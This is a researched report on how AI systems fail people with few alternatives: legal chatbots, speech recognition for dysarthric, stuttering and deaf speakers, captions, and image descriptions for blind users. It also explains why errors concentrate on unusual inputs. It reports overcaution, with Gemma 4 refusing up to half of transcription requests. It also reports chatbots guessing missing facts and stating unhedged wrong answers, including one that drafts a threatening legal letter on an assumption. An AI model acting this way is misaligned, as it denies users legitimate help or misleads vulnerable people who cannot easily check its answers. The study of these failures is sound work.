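In an earlier Duke audit, *Audit Report for Legal Information Assistant (LIA)*, Porcaro (2025) and his students studied the first six months of conversations with LIA, the chatbot on the website of Legal Aid of North Carolina, which serves people on low incomes. Duke Law reports no error rate for LIA but describes how errors arise. People tell their stories out of order and include irrelevant details, and the chatbot may then return imprecise or wrong information. Porcaro thinks designers should make sure it isn't "entirely on" users "to catch a mistake" before they file something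 in court. Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025) has since replaced the version he studied with LIA 2.0.

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, asked lawyers to judge the advice chatbots give. The researchers started from 65 court cases about people who had gone to a non-lawyer for legal help, often with serious consequences. They rewrote each person's situation as a request to a chatbot and tested 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Of the 26,910 responses, 58.4% contained legal advice, meaning the model applied the law to the person's own situation, and newer models gave it more often. Giving such advice without a licence may be illegal, but the advice can still be right, so the 58.4% is not a failure rate.

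The evidence on the quality of chatbots' legal help comes from four lawyers, who each reviewed ten conversations in their own field. In all three fields (immigration, foreclosure and personal injury), they found that chatbots failed to ask for important facts. For example, some chatbots didn't ask about neurological injuries when the case involved a car accident. One of the lawyers said clients tend to focus on broken bones, so a good lawyer asks about other injuries.

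When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. A foreclosure lawyer would first have asked about the owner's finances, because someone who can't afford the house may do better to sell it before the bank does. Forty conversations are too few to show how common these failures are, and the researchers wrote the users' side of every one. But Zhang and colleagues, who studied different models and a different country's law, also found that models failed to ask questions.

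Sometimes a chatbot guesses at facts it hasn't been given. *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, by the legal charity Georgia Appleseed, describes a mother whose son had been suspended from school for ten days for fighting. ChatGPT told her that the school had probably broken federal law by failing to test him for a learning disability, and it drafted a threatening letter. She had never asked the school to evaluate him, and nothing she had described suggested a disability that the school should have noticed. She called the charity instead of sending the letter, and her son was back at school the following week.

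The charity then gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four questions based on real conversations with parents. Five of the 12 answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one of its three raters (a lawyer, an advocate and an AI model). The chatbots handled federal education law fairly well but often missed Georgia's rules, including hearing procedures parents would need to know. Twelve answers are too few to establish an error rate, but the mother's story shows how much catching an error can depend on having someone to call. The charity can give legal help to only about 300 families a year, in a state that suspends or expels more than 130,000 students.

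### What happens to AI-drafted cases?

Cohen-Sasson followed self-represented people's cases through the federal courts, using 12,842 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit). Since nobody had recorded who used AI, he looked for signs of it in the writing and set the threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT. By this measure, about 14% of the recent complaints written without a court form were probably drafted with AI. These complaints cited more legal authorities than the others and were more likely to come from people who didn't appear earlier in the sample.

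Complaints written with AI were no more likely to win than the others, and courts dismissed them more often (61.1% versus 53.6%). AI may make a complaint look more professional without making it legally sound, or people with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI. Lawyers often turn down cases they expect to lose, while a chatbot will usually draft whatever the user asks for, so some of these complaints might never have reached a court without it. Everyone in the comparison was self-represented, so it can't show whether AI is less accurate for them than for people with lawyers.

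## How well do speech and image tools work for disabled people?

Someone who can't type may talk to a computer instead, and someone who can't read a label may photograph it. The software must first turn the speech or photograph into the right words. Even a chatbot that answers every medical question correctly will give bad advice if it receives the wrong drug name.

### From sound to text

Speech recognition software cuts a recording into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures the strength of high and low sounds in each slice. A neural network then estimates which words would produce that pattern. It learns this from a large collection of transcribed recordings.

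*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) compares two main designs for speech recognition systems. One transcribes each moment of audio mostly from its sound. The other, which includes OpenAI's Whisper, also uses the words it has already transcribed to predict the next one, much as a language model does. If the transcript so far is "a cup of", this kind of system will probably write "tea" even if the speaker slurs the word. But it may also replace an unusual word the speaker said with a more common one.

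The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

**word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken**

Suppose a nurse says "take two tablets at night" and the software writes "take ten tablets at night". Only one word in five is wrong, an error rate of 20%, but a patient who follows the transcript will take five times the right dose.

A transcript with more word errors can preserve the meaning better than one with fewer. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which the speaker said "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", a word error rate of 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which has an error rate of 40% but was the only one of the two to keep the meaning. Word error rate is still useful for comparing systems. Across 29 systems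 in the same study, it had an almost perfect negative correlation (−0.96) with scores for preserving meaning.

### Slurred and quiet speech

Current dictation systems make very few mistakes on ordinary speech. Those tested in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) had error rates of 0.8% to 2.5%.

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which the muscles used for speaking are weak or hard to control, so speech may sound slurred, slow or faint. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerves controlling movement. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 recordings of people with cerebral palsy or ALS. The table shows the word error rates, in percent, of six of the services.

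| Service | Mild dysarthria (2 speakers) | Moderate (2 speakers) | Severe (4 speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| Whisper | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |

Most speech recognition services handled mild dysarthria about as well as typical speech, so a diagnosis alone doesn't mean recognition will fail. With severe dysarthria, even the best service made about one error for every two words. GPT-4o and Gemini, which combine speech recognition with a large language model, were no better at guessing words from context than conventional systems.

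The test had only eight speakers, and people with the same severity label got quite different results. Averaged over the services, the error rate was 49.3% for one speaker labelled severe and 77.5% for another. The recordings are also public, so some of the services may have trained on them, which would make the measured error rates too low. The test left out phrases shorter than three words, including commands such as "stop", which a person who controls their home by voice might need most.

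GPT-4o made some of its errors because it sometimes switched to another language when speech was severely slurred. Telling it to transcribe the English word for word lowered its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%.

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 25 open-weight systems on 11,218 recordings from 437 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The best system had an error rate of 13.4%, and Whisper's was 14.4%. We can't infer much about severe dysarthria from these figures, because only 21 of the recordings came from people with severe impairments.

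Researchers gave models the speaker's diagnosis and a clinician's description of the speech, hoping to improve transcription. This made almost no difference to some models and made others worse. In the two models where they tried it, swapping in a description of someone else's speech hardly worsened the results, so these models weren't making much use of the content. With the extra text, Gemma 4 12B also began to treat the recordings as requests addressed to it. It refused to transcribe about 24% of them, compared with 2.4% without the text, and it refused 52% of short commands meant for a voice assistant.

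People also find some of this speech hard to understand. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, Whisper did about as well as eight untrained listeners on recordings of three patients. Some of the gap therefore comes from speech that strangers can't understand either, and perhaps no system can close it completely. But relatives or carers of someone with severe dysarthria have often learned to understand them, while most speech software hasn't been trained on that person's speech.

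Speech recognition systems can also miss words regardless of how clearly they are spoken. Zheng and colleagues note that people with Parkinson's disease often have breathy or even whispered voices. *Beyond Word Error Rate* includes a test of whispering, and several systems did almost as well on it as on ordinary speech. However, one setup of Whisper had an error rate of 1.0% on ordinary speech and 42.9% on whispering, because a filter meant to remove silence discarded much of the whispering before it reached Whisper. The test didn't use speech from people with Parkinson's disease, but a similar filter could easily remove their words too.

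### Stuttering, aphasia and deaf speech

A recording of someone who stutters can be correctly transcribed with every repeated sound, which a speech therapist may need, or with only the words the person meant to say, which is better for dictating a letter. Toyin and colleagues scored 11 systems against both kinds of transcript, using 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. The best system had an error rate of 13.9% on the intended words and Whisper had 16.1%, while the two worst were above 70%. The system that was best at transcribing every sound ranked fifth on the intended words.

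These rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.8% to 2.5% for dictation, because interviews are harder to transcribe and the researchers didn't test fluent speakers. Some of the errors were also harmless, such as "20 percent" for "twenty percent". Others lost the sentence's meaning. For example, when one speaker repeated parts of "I had therapy", the best system wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

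Aphasia is a loss of language ability, usually after a stroke. People with aphasia may start a word several times, replace it with another or be unable to find it. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier research that found word error rates of 20% to 60% on aphasic speech, with a mean of 38%. More recent figures are scarce, partly because there are few suitable recordings to test on. Sanguedolce, Price and colleagues have released what they describe as the largest collection for this purpose (*SONIVA database*, 2026). Better recognition would solve only part of the problem, because if someone says "fork" when they mean "spoon", even a perfect transcript will contain the wrong word.

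Speech recognition accuracy can vary widely among deaf speakers, so an average can be misleading. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026), 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people gave Amazon's Alexa a series of spoken commands. Alexa made no recognition errors for ten of them. It understood nothing from two others, who often couldn't wake the device, and its error rates for the remaining eight ranged from 0.6% to 30.9%. The participants all used spoken English or wanted to try it with a voice assistant, so people who rarely speak would probably have had more trouble.

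Several participants had assumed Alexa wouldn't understand them and were surprised when it did. One said they could have been "doing this all along". Another had always avoided voice-controlled devices and now wondered about buying one. Low expectations can keep people from using a tool that would work for them, and a published average for "deaf speech" could reinforce those expectations.

### What happened when systems trained on this speech

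Most commercial speech recognition systems were trained on fluent speech by people without disabilities, according to *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a paper on a captioning tool for conversations between deaf and hearing people. Progress on typical speech has therefore helped disabled speakers less. Zheng and colleagues report that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell by a factor of five for typical speakers and by a factor of three for people with dysarthria, so the ratio of dysarthric to typical error rates grew by about two-thirds.

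One cause was a shortage of recordings. Over those years, the largest public English collection suitable for training and testing systems on dysarthric speech held 22 hours from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, set out to collect far more. For a competition in 2025, it supplied about 415 hours from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a history of stroke.

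The organisers' baseline, an unmodified version of Whisper, had an error rate of 17.8%. The winning team trained an existing recognition model further on the project's recordings and reached 8.1%. The test speakers didn't appear in the training recordings, so the improvement should carry over to new speakers with similar conditions. However, having the recordings didn't guarantee an improvement, as 10 of the 22 teams failed to beat the baseline. A later version of Whisper, also without extra training, did worse than the baseline, with an error rate of 22.8%.

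The top five systems improved more for people with ALS than for people with Parkinson's disease, even though about three-quarters of the recordings came from people with Parkinson's. They cut the error rate from 16.9% to an average of 7.4% for ALS, and from 17.1% to 10.1% for Parkinson's. The test included too few people with the other three conditions to show how well the systems worked for them.

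Moure and colleagues got a similar improvement with a different model, Voxtral Small. Further training on the project's recordings lowered its error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%, again for speakers who weren't in the training data. The same method lowered the error rate of a small Gemma 4 model from 30.2% to 20.4%, which is still higher than Voxtral Small's rate before the further training.

Training a system on one person's voice can work even better. Google's Project Euphonia showed that this substantially reduces errors for people with dysarthria, according to *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026). Moure and colleagues cite a system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that needed only a few recordings of the speaker to reach an error rate of about 5%. In *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria*, a system built for one patient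 recognised 72.7% of the patient's test words, while 12 rehabilitation professionals recognised 56.8% on average. The professionals' test used only 13 different words, so this is far from understanding conversation.

Training software to learn a user's voice takes effort from the people who may find speaking most tiring. DeVries and colleagues considered including this kind of software, but decided against it because participants would have had to spend hours training it.

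### Words nobody said

Speech recognition systems that predict the next word can also invent text that isn't in the recording. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) examined Whisper's transcripts of people with and without aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and nearly 40% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for people with aphasia, possibly because their longer pauses give the system more silence in which to invent text.

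Whisper has changed since then, and the recent evidence is based on a slightly different measure. Moure and colleagues counted transcripts with more errors than the recording had words, which can happen when a model repeats a word hundreds of times or adds its own commentary. The share of such transcripts ranged from 2.6% for Voxtral Small to 27.9% for Audio Flamingo 3. Most of Audio Flamingo 3's bad transcripts contained introductory remarks, and a clearer instruction cut its rate to 2.9%.

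This count would miss short, fluent sentences that a system had invented, the kind readers are most likely to believe. Average error rates can also be a poor guide to how often a system invents text. The studies of dysarthria capped the error rate for each recording at 100%, which stops a few extreme cases from distorting the average. But it also means that a transcript with hundreds of invented words counted no more than one in which every word was wrong.

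### Captions

The person who depends on captions is often the reader rather than the speaker. When a colleague with a clear voice speaks in a meeting, deaf and hearing people get the same captions with the same mistakes, but a hearing person can hear when a caption is wrong. A deaf reader who sees a mistaken caption such as "take ten tablets at night" has to catch the error from the context, the speaker's lips or knowledge of the usual dose.

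*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites several studies that found automatic captions too inaccurate to give deaf readers full access to speech. Users seem to find automatic captions decent but worse than human ones. Among the 842 caption users in Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 53% called AI captions mostly accurate, 42% somewhat accurate and only 4% extremely accurate. Human captions were better according to 64%, while 14% preferred AI captions.

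Half of disabled users rated the captions mostly accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. These figures don't show what deaf users think, because about 90% of the disabled caption users could hear. They had other disabilities, and many people use captions because they have difficulty processing speech.

Among deaf and hard-of-hearing users, 24% reported a harmful caption error, compared with 12% of disabled users who can hear (57 of 473, although the report prints 15%) and 4% of nondisabled users. Being unable to hear the speaker can't explain why disabled users who can hear reported harm at three times the rate of nondisabled users. They may use captions for more important things, or have trouble comparing the text with the speech.

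One survey participant wrote that a word skipped in captions "almost killed my dog". A missing word is especially hard to notice when the rest of the sentence makes sense. In another case, captions wrongly attributed a racial slur to a participant's colleague. The participant realised it was a mistake but still found it distressing.

Captions can also fail when both people in a conversation depend on them. Some people who can't speak clearly type into a device that reads their words aloud in a synthetic voice, and one participant said AI captions were "horrible" at transcribing some of these voices. Captions may therefore be least accurate when a deaf person talks with someone who uses such a device.

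Even accurate captions take some work to get. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used captions daily, 47% had to set them up or request them at least half the time, compared with 22% of those who used them less often. Some users would accept slower captions if they had fewer errors. One deaf or hard-of-hearing participant suggested having the software wait for more of the sentence before transcribing an unclear word. That should help in a recorded lecture, but the delay could make it harder to join in a fast conversation.

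### Photographs taken by blind people

A blind person photographing a soup can may not know which side has the label, whether the label is in the frame or whether a hand is covering it. A sighted person can check the screen, turn the label towards the camera and retake a blurred picture. Poor light is another problem. One of Hanuschock and Silverman's respondents, who is totally blind, kept getting messages that the room was too dark and wanted the phone to turn on its torch automatically.

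In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI to describe images. About two-thirds said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part, and most needed two or three attempts. Some tools offer guidance, such as beeps that help the user find a barcode, but more people had complaints or mixed feelings about the beeps than praised them. Only six of the 86 were very confident that they would know why a photograph wasn't good enough. One respondent pointed out that people who have been blind since birth may have no idea how to fix a photograph even when a tool tells them it is bad.

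The researchers then tested four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken of household products. A description counted as correct only if it named the product, the brand and the variety, such as the flavour. Four researchers checked every description by hand, because automatic scoring might have accepted one that sounded right but named the wrong product. The table shows the percentage correct.

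| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Rotated only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Badly framed only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Blurred only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Blurred, badly framed and rotated | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| All flawed photographs | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

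GPT-4.1 was wrong about 1.5% of the clear photographs and 25.1% of the flawed ones. The researchers kept only photographs in which people could identify the product, so the flaws hadn't destroyed the information. All the models did fairly well on the clear photographs, so unfamiliar products can't explain the errors on the flawed ones either.

The models often read the large brand name but missed the small print. Llama recognised "Lemon Head" on a blurred box of sweets but not the rest of the name, Chewy Lemonhead & Friends. A blind person may already know they are holding a can of soup and want to know which kind, so the details that blur removes first are often the ones they are asking about.

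Blind people took all the photographs in this experiment, so it compares good photographs with bad ones rather than blind people with sighted people. The difference between blind and sighted people depends on how often each group takes a flawed picture. In the larger collection from which Garg and colleagues chose their images, clearly flawed photographs outnumbered clearly good ones by about two to one, even after they had removed photographs that people couldn't describe and those without text. With that mix, GPT-4.1 would identify about 83% of products, about 16 percentage points less than the 98.5% it would identify for a sighted person who took only clear photographs.

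That is only a rough estimate. Blind people took the photographs with VizWiz, an app launched in 2011, and newer phones may take sharper pictures. The models also had only one photograph, whereas a real user can take another or ask a follow-up question. But the test excluded photographs that were too poor for people to recognise the product, and real users take some of those. In earlier research that Garg and colleagues cite, only 46% of 265 photographs of medicine packages were legible. Newer models may handle blur better, but they still can't read labels that the photograph doesn't show.

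### What people gain, and how they check

Blind people in these surveys used image descriptions a great deal despite the errors. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults in 2025, of whom 1,070 had a disability. Of the blind and low-vision participants, 79% used AI to describe images. Among these users, 93% used it to read text, 78% to describe photographs and 76% to identify details such as the contents of a can. Disabled participants also reported meaningful benefits in communication and productivity, according to the foundation's main report by Silverman and colleagues.

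One benefit of these tools is that users don't have to ask another person for help. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, about two-thirds of respondents mostly or only used AI, rather than a sighted helper, to read food labels and identify toiletries, and 56% did so when personal privacy mattered most. Some found it embarrassing to show private things to a stranger. But AI tools may save or share users' images. Hanuschock and Silverman found that 60% of description users would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive papers if the tool did neither. Only 17% of disabled users would prefer it if the tool shared the images with a technology company.

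Many users know that the descriptions can be wrong. Respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey tended to prefer human help when accuracy or safety mattered most. Yet more than 45% mostly or only used AI to read medicine labels, even though several tools warn against this. More than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. Checking everything would remove much of the benefit for someone who uses AI to avoid asking for help.

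In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 59% of disabled people called image descriptions mostly accurate, compared with 52% of nondisabled people. The disabled respondents may have used better tools, had lower expectations or missed more of the errors. A panel of 32 experts had predicted the risk of missed errors in a 2025 paper from the foundation.

The most common problem in Garg and colleagues' survey was an accurate description that left out something important, such as "beans" with no mention of which kind. Users can usually notice this and ask again. Some errors are obvious, like the instruction to chew tablets from a tube of cream or the description of green beans as spark plugs. Others are harder to notice. One respondent's tool identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is severely allergic to peaches.

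People sometimes discover such errors only after acting on them. One person didn't know that a lotion was the wrong kind until someone mentioned the white film it had left on their skin. Another became suspicious and called the pharmacy because a prescription was taking far too long to finish.

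## Why do errors concentrate on unusual inputs?

AI systems tend to do worse on atypical inputs, such as a slurred sentence, a blurred photo of a soup can or a tenant's account of her eviction, than on tidier versions of the same thing. This is partly because of how developers train models and partly because of how models handle unclear or incomplete inputs. Each mechanism below works only under certain conditions, which may be one reason some studies find large gaps and others find none.

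### Training on the average

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. Normally it reduces the average loss over all the training examples:

**average loss = sum over groups of (group's share of the data × group's loss)**

Suppose one group supplies 2% of the training examples. A change to the model that lowers everyone else's loss by 0.01 lowers the average loss by 0.0098 (0.98 × 0.01). If it also raises the small group's loss by 0.4, 40 times as much, that adds back only 0.008 (0.02 × 0.4). The average still falls, so training favours the change.

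Suppose a voice assistant learns only one number, how many seconds of silence mean the speaker has finished. Most people need it to wait 1 second, but people who stutter, who supply 2% of the recordings, need 3. If training minimizes the average squared difference between the wait and what each speaker needs, the best setting is 1.04 seconds (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3). That suits most speakers almost perfectly but cuts off people who stutter. If each group supplied half the recordings, the best setting would be 2 seconds.

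A larger model may not have to compromise. If it can learn two settings and choose between them from the way a person talks, it can wait 1 second for one speaker and 3 seconds for another. It can then serve the small group without serving the majority worse, and training will reduce the small group's loss too, because that loss still counts a little. A 2% share can also be plenty of data, since 2% of a million recordings is 20,000. But a larger model won't help a group that is missing from the data or that it can't recognise from the input. If it has only a handful of examples, it may memorise them.

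The arithmetic is certain, but how much it explains of the real gaps is uncertain. Speech research gives this explanation some support. When Moure and colleagues trained an existing model further on recordings of disabled people, its error rate roughly halved. The model was no bigger, so it already had the capacity to learn these voices and had probably been trained on too few of them. But other factors matter besides a group's share of the data. The best systems in the Speech Accessibility Project's competition improved less for people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied most of the recordings, than for people with ALS.

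### Falling back on the usual answer

The model that reported 9 squares when a student had drawn 12 may have defaulted to the most common answer, which can be the best guess available. Suppose 90% of students draw 9 squares and the rest draw 12, and the photographs are so poor that counting the squares in them gives the right number only 75% of the time. A model that always reports 9 will be right on 90% of pages, compared with 75% for a model that relies on the photographs, but it will be wrong for every student who drew 12.

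In this example, falling back on the usual answer stops improving accuracy once reading the photograph gives the right answer more than 90% of the time. Models should therefore avoid these errors on clear inputs, but the DrawEduMath gap remained when a researcher redrew the pages cleanly. Either the models also had trouble reading the clean drawings, or they relied on the usual answer more than they needed to.

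The fallback also doesn't harm people who want the usual thing. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They studied the instructions that developers write for applications such as a travel adviser, not questions from the public. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left half of them out of each prompt, and checked whether the output met the missing ones anyway.

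In 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but we would expect this pattern from a system that defaults to what nearly everyone wants and often misses what matters only to some users.

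The 41.1% that Yang and colleagues report is a success rate. Lou and Shin cite it as the rate at which models fill in missing facts without saying so and then answer, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure. The mistake only slightly weakens Lou and Shin's argument, because other researchers have measured that behaviour directly.

A wrong guess of this kind can be very hard to catch. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, including one that used GPT-5.4. These agents search the web and write long reports with little supervision. The researchers removed or blurred details in the questions, for example by replacing the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers". The agents' searches then drew less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training, and the reports met the original need less well. For the two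 agents whose citations they checked, the sources supported the claims about as often as before, so a reader could check every citation without noticing that the report answered a different question.

The researchers based these changes on what three junior researchers had left out of their first attempts. Of 176 first attempts that lacked something the person later added, 37% lacked a precise term. People with less schooling probably know fewer of the right terms, although the researchers didn't test this.

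### Answering instead of asking

A model that lacks a fact could ask the user for it, but the way developers score answers may discourage this. If a right answer gets one point and anything else gets zero, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while a question scores zero. Human raters may add to the problem if they prefer direct answers.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with the key reference removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the reference was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 39.1% with the full wording to 52.0% without the reference.

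Asking protected users to some extent. Counting every question, including those the models didn't answer, the share that ended in a wrong answer was slightly lower for incomplete questions (34.5%) than for complete ones (38.5%). But the share answered correctly also fell, from 59.9% for complete questions to 31.8% for incomplete ones.

Readers had little warning that the models were guessing. About three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think", and hedges were about as common in wrong answers to incomplete questions as in wrong answers to complete ones. The models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions. Real users may fare worse, because the tenant's message about her eviction reads as a complete story, while anyone can see that "this chief" refers to somebody unnamed.

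*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger test. It gave 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 more than 35,000 questions that they shouldn't answer definitely. In one, a dog's owner asked how much prednisone to give when the prescription was for 5 milligrams per kilogram, but didn't mention the dog's weight. Any reply that held back from a definite answer counted as a success, whether it asked a question or just expressed doubt.

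Model size made almost no difference to how often models held back from answering, even between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning held back 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. On one set of medical questions, models hardly ever held back.

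The researchers also tracked a model through its training stages. Its tendency to hold back when the context lacked a key detail fell sharply after it learned from example conversations, perhaps because few of those examples had anything missing. If so, this is another case of the average-loss problem, since incomplete questions make up almost none of the data.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that older models, up to GPT-4.1, often labelled a question ambiguous when asked to judge it. When the same models just had to answer, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases. This suggests that the models noticed the ambiguity and answered anyway, but many of them also labelled clear questions ambiguous, which weakens the evidence.

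### Do newer models ask more often?

Results from 2026 show some improvement, though it is uneven. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks that people might delegate to an assistant, such as rebooking a flight. One version of each task was sound, and the other had a problem that should have made the model refuse or ask. The table lists OpenAI's models from oldest to newest and shows how often each refused or asked when it should have, counting only tasks where the model got the sound version right.

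| Model | Held back when a detail was missing (%) | Held back when the request was ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.5 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.2 | 37.1 |

The models got better at detecting missing details but showed no steady trend on ambiguous requests. Each column covers fewer than 40 pairs of tasks, so a few tasks can move a figure by 10 points or more. Across all eight kinds of problem, Google's newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, held back 22 points more often than the older Gemini 3 Flash. But Flash is also a smaller and cheaper model, so the difference may not reflect progress over time.

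The medical evidence is also mixed. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that doctors found fewer failures to seek needed context in GPT-5.5 Instant's replies than in replies from older models or other doctors. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and gave the rest to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In 28 sampled cases, the cut had removed information that the model needed for a clinical question. One independent clinician thought the models handled 46% of these cases appropriately and another thought 68%, while a panel of AI judges approved 79%. Studies that rely on AI judges may therefore make models look more careful than they are.

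The number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of progress. According to *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.0 requests for information per round, compared with 7.6 for Opus 4.5. The drop could mean that the newer model is worse at questioning or that it chooses its questions better. In the office-style tasks of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked far more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. More reasoning doesn't reliably help. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test of programming requests, nearly all models asked fewer questions than the task needed, and letting them reason for longer didn't lead them to ask more.

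The newest models still do better with people who volunteer information. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) compares simulated patients in the same medical cases, and three GPT-6 models scored 9 to 12 points higher with an informed, forthcoming patient than with a private one who was short of time. In one conversation, a caregiver asked to keep things focused, and the model did so but ended up with much less information.

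This mechanism doesn't apply when the missing fact wouldn't change the answer, and telling the model to ask questions can weaken it. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four cases written by doctors. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With instructions on how to handle a first contact, this happened in none of the 12, but the models still didn't reliably get the facts that decided the case.

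Such instructions can also lead to unnecessary questions. When Zhang and colleagues told models in the LexPilot tests to check whether a client's story was complete, the models tended to ask too many questions. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 0.72 out of 1 at distinguishing complete stories from incomplete ones. Each unnecessary question adds work for someone who finds typing or speaking tiring.

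### Errors along a chain

A spoken question can fail at several points. The software has to hear the words and work out what the person means, the model has to answer correctly, and the person has to understand the answer. The chance that everything goes right is the product of the chances at each step, where each is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded:

**chance of overall success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …**

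A voice assistant has to hear the user correctly, answer correctly and be understood. If each step works 95% of the time for one user, all three work 86% of the time. If the steps work 80%, 85% and 80% of the time for another user, all three work only 54% of the time. The two users differ by 10 to 15 points at each step but by more than 30 overall, so a study of any single step would miss most of the difference. Raising speech recognition to 95% for the second user would increase overall success only from 54% to 65%.

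These numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence because researchers usually measure one step at a time. *LHAW* (2026) offers a partial test, using long tasks with details missing from the instructions. In trials where a model asked questions, AI judges found that it asked too little 26% of the time. Among the subset of those trials where the task then failed, the share was 48%. This fits the idea that asking too little leads to failure on the task, although harder tasks might cause both problems.

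Losses compound less if the same cases fail at every step. If every question that fails at one step would also have failed at the weakest step, the second user's success rate would be 80%. Later steps can also correct earlier errors. A chatbot that receives "take ten tablets at night" from faulty speech recognition might query the dose and stop the error there.

### Do dependent users bring harder problems?

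A system could treat everyone equally well and still make more errors for people with few alternatives, because they may bring it harder problems. An uninsured patient who has put off seeing a doctor for a year may have a more complicated illness than someone who asks after two days. A tenant facing eviction may also have debts and a benefits dispute.

Models make more errors on harder questions. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, the models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong, against 34.0% of general ones. Each question appeared both with and without the reference, so the researchers could separate the effect of difficulty from that of the missing reference. Removing the reference raised the odds of an error by about the same factor for specialist and general questions. Difficulty and missing information therefore both cause errors, and neither accounts for the other's effect.

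Researchers can test whether a system serves some people worse by having different people bring it the same problem. The LexPilot pilot did this by having law students and other students describe the same cases. The comparison of correct and faulty answers to the same maths problem follows similar logic. But the LexPilot students were describing cases they had just read, not their own problems.

A study of real users could avoid this by collecting two accounts of each person's problem, one in the person's own words and one from a professional who had interviewed them. The researchers would give both accounts to the same model and have experts judge the answers against the full facts. Suppose the results looked like this (the numbers are invented):

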